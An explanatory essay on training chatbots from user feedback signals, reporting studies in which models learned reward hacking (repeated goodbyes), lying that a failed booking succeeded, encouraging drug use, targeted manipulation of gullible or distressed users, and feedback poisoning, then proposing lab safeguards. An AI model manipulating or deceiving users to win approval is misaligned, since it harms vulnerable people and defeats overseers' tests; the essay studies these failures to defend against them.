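Meta tested a similar approach on an ordinary chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI messages would get a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, but Meta raised the share to 10% in the million examples used for training.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked the actual rate of hearts from users (a correlation of 0.95). Meta then trained new versions with different weights on hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tested each in live use on at least a million prompts.

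| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to a user who was still talking. At the highest weight, a million responses would get about 280 more hearts and contain "bye" about 20,800 more times. The correlation of 0.95 came from models that hadn't been trained on hearts, so it couldn't show how well the score would work once a model was trained to raise it.

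Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model learned to penalise refusals. Paid raters following a safety guideline would have prevented much of this bias. Meta tried to filter out such examples but saw little improvement, so it relied on the separate safety reward instead.

A user's next message can be more informative than a heart reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of messages, users tried again with feedback or clarification, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise. A retry such as "No, just the typos" would show both that the user is unhappy and why.

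The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the new version. In a small study with ten people, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 72.6% of the time. Without a quality filter, most of the improvement disappeared, and the gain on the user satisfaction test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The filter relied on a reward model, so training directly on user comments still needed some of the judgment that raters usually supply.

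This experiment used saved conversations, and nobody has shown the same gain in a live chatbot. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a Llama model, so some of the users' comments were probably about faults that the new answers didn't have.

The two studies suggest that hearts can misrepresent what most users want. Training on hearts made Meta AI more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. But when Jin and colleagues used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer serious, professional answers and only 4.9% casual, humorous ones. People may use the two chatbots for different things, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a lab that relies only on hearts learns mostly about conversations in which people feel like sending one.

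A vendor knows whom it has hired, but anyone with an account can also send feedback intended to change a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Raters protect against a more serious problem, which is that a model may adapt its answers to the weaknesses of the person scoring them. Raters usually judge someone else's conversation, so the model generally has no information about them. When users score their own conversations, anything they have told the model may help it get a higher score.

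Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that had already had safety training, to get more approval from users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and to tell users falsely that the booking had gone through.

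The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. A small minority is enough to teach this behavior because the model can treat users differently, gaining the minority's approval without losing anyone else's.

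If harmful encouragement raised approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and the new model would score better in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to show that the model had become worse.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Harmful encouragement remained common even when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

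The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. Language models played the users and gave the feedback, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. They point out that repeating the experiment with real users would be costly and could be unethical. Two later studies provide related evidence but did not repeat the experiment.

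In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that didn't fit their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. But in separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Real users therefore sometimes reward this behaviour, though the findings don't show that training on thumbs ratings caused it.

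In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to promote an option they wouldn't normally recommend. Twelve of them used customers' distress or money troubles to push it. This behavior came from the instruction, not from training on feedback. The paper also cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden goal raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated these advisers as helpful, so users may not notice when they are being manipulated.

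### Which signals can safely take the short path

An accepted code edit and a thumbs-up on personal advice both mean that a user was pleased. But a programmer can read the code, run it and undo it, often within minutes. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner gives a thumbs-up before acting on the answer and will never learn how the alternative would have gone. The answer may also change the standards the person uses to judge it.

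A signal is safer to train on directly if the user can see the result, harm shows up quickly, the user can undo it, and the model can't easily influence the verdict. The table applies these tests to several tasks. The last column gives suggestions based on the studies above and doesn't describe any lab's policy.

| Task | Early signal | What it can miss | Better evidence | Suggested path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
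| Completing a line of code | The user accepts it | Rare bugs | Whether the line stays and passes tests | Update within hours |
| A large code change | The user accepts it | Security flaws; code that is hard to maintain | Defects and reversals over the next month | Update after weeks |
| Correcting typos | The user keeps the text | Errors the user didn't notice | A second check of a sample | Update within hours |
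| Booking a ticket | The user says thanks | A booking that doesn't exist | The airline's record | Short, if the reward uses the record |
| Medical or relationship advice | A thumbs-up | Nearly all later consequences | Follow-up questions and expert review | Don't train on thumbs directly |

Even the safest tasks carry some risk. A programmer may accept code with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. Coding conversations can also turn personal, so a lab should sort individual requests rather than whole products. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on personal advice are still useful for finding conversations to review, as long as the lab doesn't use them as the reward.

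### Safeguards for fast updates

Measuring satisfaction after a delay is the most direct defence against signals that look good only at first. For code, this can be automatic. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports both how often programmers accept suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep. For other tasks, a lab could ask a random sample of users two or four weeks later whether the answer helped and whether they would want similar advice again. The sample should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since they may be the least satisfied.

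Users' later satisfaction isn't enough to judge advice that can change what they believe. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Independent experts should therefore also review a sample of the conversations, with users' permission.

Delayed measures also can't keep up with rapid updates. A lab that releases a new version every five hours makes about 134 updates in the four weeks before the first follow-up results arrive. To measure their combined effect, the lab needs a comparison group, such as a small random group of users who stay on the original version for those four weeks. Urgent safety fixes should still go to everyone.

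Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss gradual decline. If every update made answers 0.1% less useful, no single test would detect the change, but the model would be about 13% less useful after 134 updates. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 79% requires roughly 25,600 users in each group. If the decline affected only a vulnerable 2% of users, a random sample would need about 1.3 million people per group to include enough of them.

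It is cheaper to test for targeting directly. Jiang and colleagues sent models pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" and a version in which the customer was calm. A lab could send such pairs to the model before and after an update and calculate:

targeting = (change in manipulative answers to vulnerable users) − (change for other users)

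If manipulative answers rise from 2% to 12% for anxious users and from 2% to 4% for calm ones, targeting, measured as the gap between the two groups, has risen by 8 percentage points. This comparison detects targeting only of vulnerabilities the lab thinks to test. In the study, programs trained to detect exploitation did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend also inspecting conversations from the model's training data, where it may respond to cues that nobody anticipated.

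Limits on change can keep a bad reward from doing much damage before anyone notices. A lab can set a maximum change per update for habits it measures, such as flattery, refusals, questions and goodbyes, and hold any update that exceeds it. It should also limit the total change from the fixed version that the comparison group uses, because small changes add up. If flattery could rise by half a percentage point every five hours, it could rise by nearly 17 points in a week. The lab should also count corrections that haven't yet shown up in the delayed measures, or it may overshoot as in the earlier calculation.

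Labs should also limit each user's influence. If 10,000 ordinary users send one reaction each and 50 hostile accounts send 200 each, the hostile accounts supply half of all reactions. If the lab counts only one reaction per account, their share falls to 0.5%. This won't stop someone who can open thousands of accounts, so the lab should also delay an update when many new accounts suddenly agree.

Finally, the lab needs a rollback procedure that it has practised. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours, long enough for nearly five updates on a five-hour cycle. The lab must first stop the automatic updates, or the next one will replace the restored model. It must then set aside feedback collected since the last good version, because the restored model may learn the same habit again if it is trained on those conversations. A monthly rehearsal on a small share of traffic would show how long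 this takes and whether the old version still works with the product's current tools.
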